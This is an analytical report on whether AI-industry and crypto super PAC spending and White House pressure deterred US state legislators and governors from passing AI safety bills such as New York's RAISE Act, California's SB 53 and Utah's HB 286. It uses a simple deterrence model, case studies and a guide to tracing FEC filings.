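The decision facing a sponsor can be reduced to four quantities. A legislator drops a bill when q × d × V is greater than B, where:

- q is the chance that sponsoring the bill will make the legislator a target;
- d is how much an attack would reduce the legislator's chance of winning;
- V is the value of holding office;
- B is the benefit of sponsoring the bill, on the same scale as V.

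The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from data on real legislators.

| Situation | q | d | V | The legislator or governor gives up a bill worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 |
| After one visible attack on a colleague | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 |
| After the attack, with counter-spending promised | 0.5 | 0.04 | 100 | 2 |
| After the attack, if backlash cancels out the ads | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
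| A governor | 0.9 | 0.01 | 200 | 1.8 |

Before the attack, a legislator will sponsor any bill worth more than 2 to them. Afterwards the bill has to be worth more than 5, even though the group has spent nothing against this legislator. Legislators who care deeply about the issue or expect it to bring them a lot of attention will still sponsor their bills. The threat stops bills worth between 2 and 5, which probably come from legislators with only a moderate interest in AI.

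The threat's effect depends on what legislators believe about q and d, and those beliefs could be wrong. They could reasonably disagree about what Bores's defeat implies for d, because he lost by only four points but had more AI money behind him than against him. A legislator in a safe seat with no serious primary opponent has little to fear, while one who plans to run for Congress, as Bores did, has more at stake.

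A group's budget limits how high q can go. Leading the Future had about $20 million left after the election, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The same money would cover a hundred state legislative races at the average amount Meta's committee spent on each one in Illinois, so a threat against state legislators running for reelection is much cheaper to carry out. A bill's supporters can lower the risk to each sponsor by recruiting more of them, since no group can afford to attack everyone.

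### How backlash and counter-spending weaken the threat

In the table, counter-spending that cuts d from 0.1 to 0.04 cancels the entire effect of the attack on the legislator's colleague. Public First hopes to achieve roughly this. Brad Carson, its co-leader, told NOTUS that politicians should not have to fear "that the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy. Like a threat, a promise of counter-spending works only if legislators believe it. Public First's support for Bores shows that it will spend heavily on a race for Congress, but not that it would do so for a state senator in Utah.

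Backlash can reduce d to zero, or below zero if the attack wins the sponsor more votes than it loses. The threat then gives the sponsor no reason to back down, however likely the attack is. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, argues in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that voters often reject industry money once they learn about it. Her examples are two Illinois Democrats, La Shawn Ford and US Senate candidate Juliana Stratton, who won their primaries after speaking out against the crypto industry's spending. But both may have won because they were strong candidates, and Bores's rise in the polls is no clearer as evidence of backlash.

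The theory applies equally to money on the other side. Public First could, in principle, deter a legislator from supporting preemption by threatening to fund a primary opponent. But it has spent very little on attacks, so politicians have had little reason to expect it to punish them.

### Why governors are different

Many legislators could sponsor a bill, but only the governor can sign it, so a group that wants to stop it knows whom to pressure, and q may be close to 1. However, d is usually small, because a governor is already well known and runs in an expensive statewide race, where even $8 million would pay for only a modest part of what voters see. In the table, the governor gives up fewer bills than the legislator who has just watched a colleague come under attack, even though the governor is almost certain to be attacked. A governor in a tight race would have more to fear, and one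 who is retiring from politics would have almost nothing.

Governors also have more options. A sponsor who drops a bill loses most of the credit for it, but a governor can negotiate a weaker version, sign it and still claim an achievement. If that version satisfies the group, q falls sharply and B falls only a little. Threats against governors should therefore lead to amendments more often than vetoes.

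### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. By October 2024, Fairshake had raised more than $200 million and spent more than $132 million on that year's elections, according to The Intercept (2024). Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former employee of Coinbase, the crypto exchange that provides much of Fairshake's money, who described the super PAC's purpose as "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection." Fairshake had little interest in explaining crypto to voters.

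Fairshake's first major target was Katie Porter, a progressive Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. It spent $10 million against her, according to Fortune (2024), and she lost in the March 2024 primary. One ad accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies and made no argument about crypto, CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported. Some people in the industry found Porter an odd choice. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, had also spent money in all 29 races that Fairshake's main committee targeted. Fairshake may therefore owe part of its reputation to races that AIPAC was helping to win.

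Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, was a more obvious target because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto. A Fairshake affiliate spent about $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, with ads that promised manufacturing jobs and tougher immigration policy. When Brown lost in November 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points the same day, so Brown might have lost without Fairshake's spending.

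The two networks share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. They also share a founder, Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who White reports helped to establish Fairshake and sits on Coinbase's board. White found seven races in which both networks' Republican arms had spent money, always for the same candidate. Dal Bó and colleagues predicted that pressure groups would value people with a known record of carrying out punishments, and Vlasto's work for Fairshake gives him such a record. In 2025, when Brown was preparing to run again, The Land quoted Vlasto as saying that voters had found the agenda of Brown and Senator Elizabeth Warren "deeply out of touch with Ohio values". Fairshake had $141 million in the bank at the time.

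### Did Fairshake change votes in Congress?

Many people in Washington believe that the threat of spending by the crypto industry swayed legislators. Most Democrats in the House opposed crypto legislation in 2024, but 102 House Democrats voted in 2025 for the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. In the Senate, 18 Democrats had supported the bill as it advanced, according to Fortune (2025).

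The most direct evidence of fear comes from a private group chat of Democratic operatives and industry advocates who were pushing Democratic senators to support the crypto bill. Jacobin's *Dems Are Being Pushed to Support Crypto for Political Gain* (2025) reported that they called rejecting the industry's demands "political suicide". The participants, who wanted the bill to pass, used the threat as an argument, but the chat does not show that it persuaded any senator.

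The industry was also fairly open about tying its spending to votes. An industry source told NOTUS there was "no question" that votes would guide its spending in 2026 (*The Cryptocurrency Industry Wants CLARITY When Congress Returns*). In *Democrats in crypto talks are working against the campaign-season clock*, Mueller (2025) expected crypto super PACs to start spending against senators who stood in the way of the next bill, the Clarity Act, which covers how regulators should treat digital assets.

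*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that House Democrats who had received more crypto money were more likely to vote for the GENIUS Act. Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote, or about 22% higher odds for $100,000. But the study measures money that members received, not money that they feared an opponent would receive, and donors may have given to members who already agreed with them. Members who had won narrowly were no more likely to vote yes than those who had won easily. This is some evidence against fear as the main cause, since an attack should be most dangerous in a close seat. However, the comparison could miss members who feared a primary challenge.

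Other evidence suggests that the threat had limits. In May 2024, before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill similar to the Clarity Act. In July 2025, after his defeat, 78 voted for the Clarity Act, only seven more. The earlier support had other possible causes, including a decision by House Democratic leaders not to urge members to vote no (Fortune, 2024). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who had benefited from $10 million in crypto spending, at first voted against the GENIUS Act (White, *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*).

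In May 2026 Fairshake held $165 million and had not announced its targets, which under Chamon and Kaplan's theory should have given it a great deal of influence. Even so, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee voted nine to two against the Clarity Act that month, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). By late July Democrats were still "nervously eying" the industry's money (The Intercept, 2026), but the full Senate had not voted. Fairshake may have made some Democrats more willing to support crypto bills, especially fairly narrow ones like the GENIUS Act, but it could not make most of them support whatever the industry wanted.

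### Brown's return to the Senate

Brown ran again in 2026 for Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had given up to become vice president. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, considerably more than in 2024, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In November Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted (Jackson, 2026, *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race*).

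Neither of Brown's two races isolates the effect of the money. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias 2026) attributes his victory to a campaign about the cost of living, and Trump was not on the ballot this time. But a threat depends on reputation, and Brown's defeat had done more than any other race to build Fairshake's. White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that this dominance is now much weaker. If so, legislators who watched both races now put d lower than they did before. Some of them may also fear Leading the Future less.

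### What a threat needs, and what would count as evidence

For a threat to work, legislators must believe that the group has the money and will spend it, and that an attack would hurt them. They must also know what would provoke an attack, as they did once Leading the Future tied its campaign against Bores to the RAISE Act.

For the threat to work, legislators must also expect to be spared if they give in, because a politician who expects an attack either way has no reason to do so. Before his second race, Brown softened his tone on crypto and promised to keep an open mind, but crypto-backed groups attacked him anyway. The Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* reported $8 million in spending by a conservative super PAC and its sister group. Leading the Future has been clearer about what it will accept, since it supports the RAISE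 Act as amended.

Research on federal agencies suggests what evidence of intimidation might look like. *Influence by Intimidation*, by Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese, treats lobbying as a signal of how hard a company is prepared to fight later. It looks for a chilling effect, in which officials never propose a rule, and a retreating effect, in which they propose one and then withdraw it. The data cover 69 agencies from 2008 to 2014, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. A one-standard-deviation increase in business lobbying was associated with 25% fewer proposed rules. When companies that had lobbied an agency heavily then objected to a proposal, the agency was almost certain to withdraw it. Older lobbying seemed to matter less, so a threat may fade unless it is renewed.

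Agency officials do not run for office, so these results do not transfer directly to legislators. In a statehouse, chilling would mean that vulnerable legislators introduced fewer or weaker AI safety bills than similar legislators in safe seats after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores. Retreat would mean that sponsors or governors weakened bills soon after a threat, in ways that the group had asked for. Comparing vulnerable legislators with safe ones is essential because federal pressure and ordinary lobbying affect both.

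Statements by the people involved would help show whether a threat of spending changed a sponsor's decision, especially private ones made at the time, such as messages between legislators and their staff. Public statements are less reliable, because a legislator who gave in has reason to deny it, and a sponsor who wants donations may exaggerate the danger. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella argue in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006) that threats also make public office less attractive to capable people. This effect may be the hardest to detect, because someone who decides not to run leaves no bill or vote to study.

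## Whether the pressure changed what governors and legislators did

No governor or legislator has publicly admitted to changing an AI safety bill out of fear of campaign spending. The evidence for intimidation is therefore indirect, mostly the timing of events and what people close to the negotiations believed. It is strongest in New York, where Governor Hochul proposed to rewrite the RAISE Act three weeks after Leading the Future named the bill's sponsor as its first target, though she also had other reasons to rewrite it.

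### Lobbying against the RAISE Act

Investors opposed the RAISE Act before any large AI super PACs existed. On May 29, 2025, two weeks before the legislature passed the bill, prominent New York venture capitalists wrote to the leaders of both chambers with concerns about it, according to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). After it passed, its opponents turned to Governor Hochul, who could sign it, veto it or ask for chapter amendments.

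The American Innovators Network ran the most visible campaign. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor to Leading the Future, set up the group with allies to speak for AI startups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that by early October 2025 the group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York. State records showed more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts. One contract, with J Strategies, was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organizing online petitions. The group had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the act had appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

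In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the group sent New Yorkers text messages urging them to oppose the act. Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor in the state Senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that well-financed organizations were paying for texts "saying the RAISE Act will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried two years earlier to stop another of his bills, which became law.

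The ads and texts were meant to persuade Hochul or to make the RAISE Act look unpopular, which was difficult when polls showed 84% of New Yorkers favored it. None of this pressure threatened her own election. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in early December that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

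People close to the process guessed the outcome in October, telling Transformer that Hochul was unlikely to veto the bill outright but might weaken it under industry pressure. Leading the Future did not name Bores as a target until November 17. The October forecast suggests that ordinary lobbying could have been enough to produce the changes, although Leading the Future had already launched by October and had listed New York among its first four states.

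### How Hochul rewrote the bill

When Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, its leaders also promised to "aggressively oppose" policymakers and candidates who followed a similar path, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025). Hochul, who was running for reelection in 2026, might reasonably have thought that this would include her if she signed the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it.

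On Tuesday, December 9, Hochul's office sent the legislature a draft that replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. For *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky interviewed two people who had read the draft. One of them saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto", because the largest developers already had to follow the same rules in California. New York would mainly have gained the power for its own attorney general to punish violations.

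Legislators took the draft as a final offer. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, three people with knowledge of the talks thought a veto was likely if Hochul did not change her position, because legislative leaders would not accept a plain copy of California's law. She did, and the two sides reached a deal in time for her to sign the act on December 19. Bores and Gounardes introduced the resulting chapter amendment on January 8, 2026.

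| | Passed by the legislature, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 9 | Agreed chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
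| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When a report is due | On evidence of an increased risk of harm | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and part of the fine for repeat violations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that developers' safety plans must describe their measures in "detail", and that New York's new AI oversight office will have broader authority than California's. Gounardes said the sponsors had "fought back" against an attempt by technology and venture capital interests to write their own safety law. Even so, the San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from SB 53 are about 95% identical to California's text.

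The change to incident reports may matter more than the smaller fines. If a hacker stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and are needed to run a copy of it, the original act would have required the developer to report the theft at once. Under the chapter amendment, the developer has to do so only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if the developer judges that it poses a catastrophic risk. Gounardes had written the original provision to close this gap in California's law.

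The original act would have taken effect if the legislature had not passed the chapter amendment by March 19, so the sponsors could in principle have kept their stronger law by doing nothing. Gounardes's office never suggested this and said that failing to pass the amendment would mean the legislature was not doing its job. A legislature that broke such a deal would probably face more vetoes in later years.

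### Was Hochul afraid of the super PAC?

The most direct claim that Hochul acted out of fear comes from one of the people who had read her draft, who told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The source was guessing, and nothing in the article indicates that Hochul or her staff had said this. Both of Lapowsky's sources thought the rewrite weakened the bill, so they were not neutral.

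Bores believed that the campaign against him was partly aimed at Hochul. After she proposed the rewrite, he told Rolling Stone that his reaction to the attack had been, "Oh, this is a message to the governor," according to Fox News. He said the donors wanted her "to be intimidated by the idea they might target her next". Bores knew the negotiations from the inside, but he was also running for Congress on his fight with these donors, and the story helped his campaign. His account is better evidence of what the donors seemed to want than of how Hochul felt. By June 2026 he was giving voters a more cheerful version, saying "we won" after "a clash with Governor Kathy Hochul's office" (Bores, 2026).

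Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges every bill on its merits. The accusation was that Hochul feared spending against her, which the statement about donations does not address. Judging bills on their merits would rule out that motive, but any governor's office would claim to do so whether or not it was true.

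Think Big released its ad about the RAISE Act in the same week that Hochul sent her draft to the legislature, so even if the ad came first, it had only a day or two to influence the draft. Over the next ten days, Hochul moved toward the sponsors, the opposite of what the ad was meant to achieve if it was aimed at Albany. Her concessions may have been normal bargaining after a tough opening offer, but they make it hard to argue that the ad had much effect. If a threat influenced her, it was more likely the November announcement.

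The content of the rewrite does fit a retreat under pressure. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and startups had been asking for a bill closer to SB 53, which is what Hochul proposed. In some ways she went further than the local industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the trade group for New York's technology companies, preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. It seems more likely that her staff wanted a text identical to California's and did not go through it clause by clause than that she overreacted out of fear.

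### Other reasons for the rewrite

Matching California was a reasonable goal in itself. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs". Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. The wish to match California explains the choice of text better than fear does. It is less clear why Hochul valued uniformity more than the stronger protections. The industry had argued for uniformity for months, so its lobbyists may have persuaded her.

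President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is a less convincing explanation. He signed it on December 11, two days after Hochul sent her draft, although news outlets had reported in November that the White House was preparing one. Copying California would have given New York little protection, because the administration was likely to challenge those two states' laws first. Hochul also did not present the final law as a concession to the administration. On the day she signed it, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

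Both supporters and opponents of the bill raised money for Hochul's campaign. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser for her that was attended by AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the technology investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC had also held fundraisers for her. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill for months to collect as much as possible from both sides, which would explain the delay but not her decision. These accounts don't give the amounts raised by the bill's opponents, so they don't show which side gave her more.

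The *San Francisco Public Press* states that Leading the Future donated to Hochul's reelection campaign, which seems to be a mistake. The only gift the article describes is Conway's help with a fundraiser in San Francisco, and Conway is an individual investor who also backs the super PAC. The article also credits Leading the Future with an effort to recruit people to "champion responsible AI", but Transformer had found that effort in the American Innovators Network's lobbying contract. The donor's identity matters because a gift from Conway might win Hochul's goodwill, while a super PAC would influence her mainly through what it might spend against her.

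Gounardes's account suggests that the people involved did not sharply separate lobbying from the threat of election spending. During the talks on the chapter amendment, he said, "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". He described Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups as working in a "tag-team", with some attacking the bill while others went after Bores by "activating their political arm". Hochul may have seen it the same way, in which case it would be hard to tell, even from her private messages, how much of the pressure on her came from lobbying and how much from the threat of election spending.

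Hochul openly challenged the technology industry in 2026. In July she signed a one-year moratorium on building the largest data centers. She told The Verge in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul thinks AI should be ‘less evil’* that data center companies have "more money than God", do not need tax breaks and come into small towns "like big bullies". But she also told Axios in *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026) that Democrats should avoid demonizing business. Many voters had turned against data centers by then, and Hochul pointed out that her Republican opponent supported them, so the moratorium carried less political risk than a strict AI law had in December. Signing it suggests that she had no lasting fear of the industry, though she may have feared it temporarily.

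The evidence that the threat of spending changed the RAISE Act is suggestive but weak. The threat came when it could have influenced Hochul, and she changed the bill in the direction the industry wanted. But lobbyists had been asking for the same changes, insiders had predicted them before Bores became a target, and the only person who said Hochul was scared was guessing. The threat may have added to pressure that was already enough to change the bill.

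### Newsom and SB 53

Governor Newsom had to decide on California's SB 53 just as the first AI super PACs appeared. Leading the Future launched in late August 2025, and Meta announced its California super PAC a day later. *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (Çelebi, 2025) described the Meta group as one for candidates critical of laws like SB 53. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that Meta launched its national committee for state elections in the second half of September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk.

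Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, about a week after that launch. He had until October 13 to decide, according to The Sacramento Bee (2025). If the announcements were meant to make him veto the bill, they failed.

The final amendments to SB 53 made it much easier for the industry to accept. They cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident-reporting rules and removed outside audits, the San Francisco Public Press found. Technology lobbyists had complained about earlier versions and came to the Capitol in large numbers in the last weeks before the vote. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it.

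Intimidation more plausibly influenced these late changes than the governor's decision to sign. Legislators made the changes in the weeks before the bill passed in mid-September, around the time that Leading the Future and Meta announced their plans. Wiener, the sponsor, was about to run for Congress and could have worried about becoming a target. But he did not respond to a request for records of his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release them, citing an exemption in the state's open records law. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether Wiener was worried about the super PACs or just needed to win over Newsom.

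Wiener had good reason to write SB 53 to suit Newsom, even without pressure from a super PAC. Newsom's views were well known, and he had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. When he vetoed it, he set up a group of academics and other experts to advise on AI policy. The group's June 2025 report helped lay the groundwork for SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

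The comparison between the two bills also counts against a large effect. Newsom vetoed the strict bill before Leading the Future existed and signed the mild one a month after the group launched. He may have been hard to intimidate, because he was nearing the end of his time as governor and the new groups had not yet attacked anyone. There is no real evidence that intimidation affected his decision, and too little evidence to judge whether it affected the late amendments.

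### Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo

HB 286, Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in the Utah House, shows that officials can kill an AI safety bill without any campaign money. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long and calls the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

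Axios reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. A person familiar with those conversations said the officials did not propose any changes that would make the bill acceptable. The memo gave no legal reason for opposing it. Fiefia said publicly that he and the White House "did not fully align on the path forward", and he did not withdraw his support for the bill.

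HB 286 died within weeks of the White House memo. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*). McKay had an interest in the bill, which the center had supported, but the timing supports this account. A House committee had already approved HB 286 when the White House intervened, and progress stopped soon afterwards.

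Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of pressure changing the fate of an AI safety bill, because the record shows which office applied the pressure and when. The pressure came from the federal government, which can sue a state or withhold grants, rather than from a super PAC. There is no sign that Leading the Future or Meta threatened anyone in Utah over the bill.

In a Republican state, though, legislators may fear the White House partly because President Trump could support a challenger in their next primary. If Utah's senators had that worry, it was much the same one a super PAC tries to create, but no donor had to spend money to create it. Fiefia's own victory in June showed that a legislator could defy the White House and still win, but his colleagues had to decide on HB 286 months before that.

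Florida was similar to Utah, except that pressure from the White House and political spending were both present at once. Governor DeSantis's AI "bill of rights", which was mostly about chatbots and children, passed the state Senate in early March. Daniel Perez, the speaker of the House, refused to bring it to a vote, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Leading the Future was also funding a state committee in Florida, but there is no evidence that Perez was thinking about the money.

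In Utah, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws also spent money. Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January 2026, days before he introduced HB 286, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The group had registered lobbyists in the state in the preceding months. Fiefia was already committed to the issue and had been co-leading a national task force of state legislators on AI policy since at least September 2025. Encode therefore probably donated because of his views, although the timing alone looks worse than anything known about Hochul and Leading the Future. The same caution about timing should apply when an industry donation comes shortly before a decision the industry likes.

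### What legislators say about fear

Most sponsors who have spoken publicly say the threats have not deterred them. When Leading the Future named Bores, he answered, "We won't be intimidated by a few Trump mega-donors." The same week, legislators in several states told Pluribus News that the industry's opposition had made them more determined. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, said states had "a mandate now" to use the power they had protected from federal preemption.

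In September 2025, shortly after the first super PACs launched, Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont who co-led the task force with Fiefia, said in a joint statement that America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses". Early in the 2026 session, Priestley wrote an article for a Vermont business magazine, *AI Doesn’t Wait. States Can’t Either*. In it she called Trump's executive order, which threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband grants, an "aggressive attempt to intimidate states". She did not mention super PACs. She wrote that Vermont's leaders were "not backing down".

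Republicans have been more open about feeling pressure, and they too described pressure from the White House. Fifty Republican state legislators wrote to Trump in early March 2026 that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. Axios reported that fear of angering the administration was discouraging work on AI bills in several states. One of the letter's signers, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was reworking a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood and planned to ask the White House for its views only once the bill was ready.

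Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, has blamed money more directly than any other legislator. He sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced with a weaker law in May 2026. Rodriguez told his colleagues that the act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor*. He does not seem to have meant election spending against legislators. Colorado was also under pressure from its governor, Jared Polis, and from a federal lawsuit. The act was not an AI safety bill, so the case is at most a parallel.

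Other sponsors narrowed their bills for practical reasons. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had twice failed to pass a broad AI law. In November 2025 he said his next bill would focus on hiring and other employment decisions, because those protections "are the ones that we can get now". His two defeats are enough to explain the change. Connecticut passed rules on AI in employment in 2026.

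This testimony comes only from legislators who kept going, and one who quietly decided not to introduce a bill would have little reason to call a journalist. People on the safety side believe the attacks are mainly meant to deter other legislators from introducing bills. Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of Guardrails Alliance, told Wimbish of The American Prospect that the donors were "trying to teach someone in a similar position not to do it". Thomas is an opponent of the donors, and she was describing their intent rather than the effect on legislators. No legislator has said publicly that the attacks deterred them, and no published survey of legislators on the question has come to light.

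### Bills before and after August 2025

Legislators introduced more AI bills after the super PACs appeared than before, which suggests that the threat did not frighten legislators as a group. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 1,093 AI bills across all 50 states in the 2025 sessions, nearly all of which would have come before Leading the Future's launch in late August. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, that by June 2026 legislators had already introduced more than in the previous year.

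But these totals are a poor measure of intimidation. They count bills on everything from deepfakes to AI in therapy, and the super PACs' donors care much more about some of these subjects than others. An increase in chatbot bills could have hidden a drop in bills on frontier models. Interest in AI was also growing quickly, so the total might have risen even faster without the threat of super PAC spending. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety bills alone, or one that separates sponsors in difficult races from those in safe seats.

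The laws that states passed in 2026 show that legislators in both parties were still willing to regulate AI companies. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Connecticut, Utah and Washington required developers to mark digital content so that people can tell whether AI created or altered it. Most of these laws did not really test the threat of political spending, however, because they did not deal with catastrophic risks and the White House had said it would not challenge state laws that protect children.

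Illinois is the best counterexample to the claim that the spending intimidated legislators. Its SB 315 requires outside audits, which Bores had dropped from drafts of the RAISE Act and California had removed from SB 53. The bill passed almost unanimously in the spring of 2026, months after Leading the Future began attacking Bores. Illinois was one of Leading the Future's first four states, and Meta's committee had just spent money on legislative primaries there. Governor Pritzker signed the bill less than two weeks after Bores lost.

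When the Associated Press asked about Trump's threats against state laws, Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The near-unanimous vote must also have helped, because no super PAC can attack a whole legislature. The industry was also less opposed by then, since OpenAI had proposed in June to make the existing state laws the model for a federal one. The threat did not stop a stronger law in Illinois, but it is unclear how the same legislators would have voted on a bill as strict as SB 1047.

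The threat also became less credible as the year went on. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October the AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. By then, a legislator had less reason to expect an attack than in December 2025, when the ads against Bores were new.

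By September, opposition to data centers was putting pressure even on governors who had been receptive to the industry, including Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Groups that want stricter rules, some with funding connected to Anthropic, could now afford permanent lobbyists in state capitals. Industry lobbyists were giving up on preventing state regulation altogether.

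## How the spending is traced

Public records cover election spending fairly well. Anyone can reconstruct most of the campaign against Alex Bores from online filings, for example, because a super PAC has to report what it spends on a federal race. The records contain very little about the fear that such spending creates, because they don't cover private conversations, such as a lobbyist warning a governor's aide.

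### From registration to advertisement

The search usually starts with the name of the committee, which appears on its ads. A new super PAC must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within ten days, on a form that lists its address, treasurer, bank and affiliated committees. The form doesn't state the committee's aims. Think Big's later reports are more useful, because Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future signed them. Each committee also gets a permanent number, which helps when names are similar. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists "Public First Action Inc", "Public First Action" and "Public First" as three separate donors. The first two are the same non-profit, and the third is a super PAC.

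Committees disclose their donors in monthly or quarterly reports, with an extra report before some elections. The reports list each named donor's employer and the date and amount of the gift. They are reliable but slow. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May 2026, according to Jenkins, but the committee's report for that quarter was not due until July 15, three weeks after the New York primary. This schedule keeps voters from learning who paid for many ads until the election is over, as Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) complained during early voting. A super PAC that forms in the last weeks of a campaign may name no donors at all before the vote.

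A committee's largest donor is often another committee, whose own donors then have to be traced. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future. The only other large gift was $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. Koltai had counted $20 million in transfers from Leading the Future. The figures probably differ because the two committees' latest reports ended on different dates.

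Spending on ads appears much faster. In the last 20 days before an election, a committee must report any independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Before that, it has 48 hours, and the threshold is $10,000. A typical FEC report, filed by Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 10, lists three payments to the firm Bryson Gillette in support of Bores: $209,269 for digital ads, $212,520 for television time and $36,000 for production. They total $457,789 and bring the committee's spending on the race to $3,940,459. An officer also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not coordinate with the candidate.

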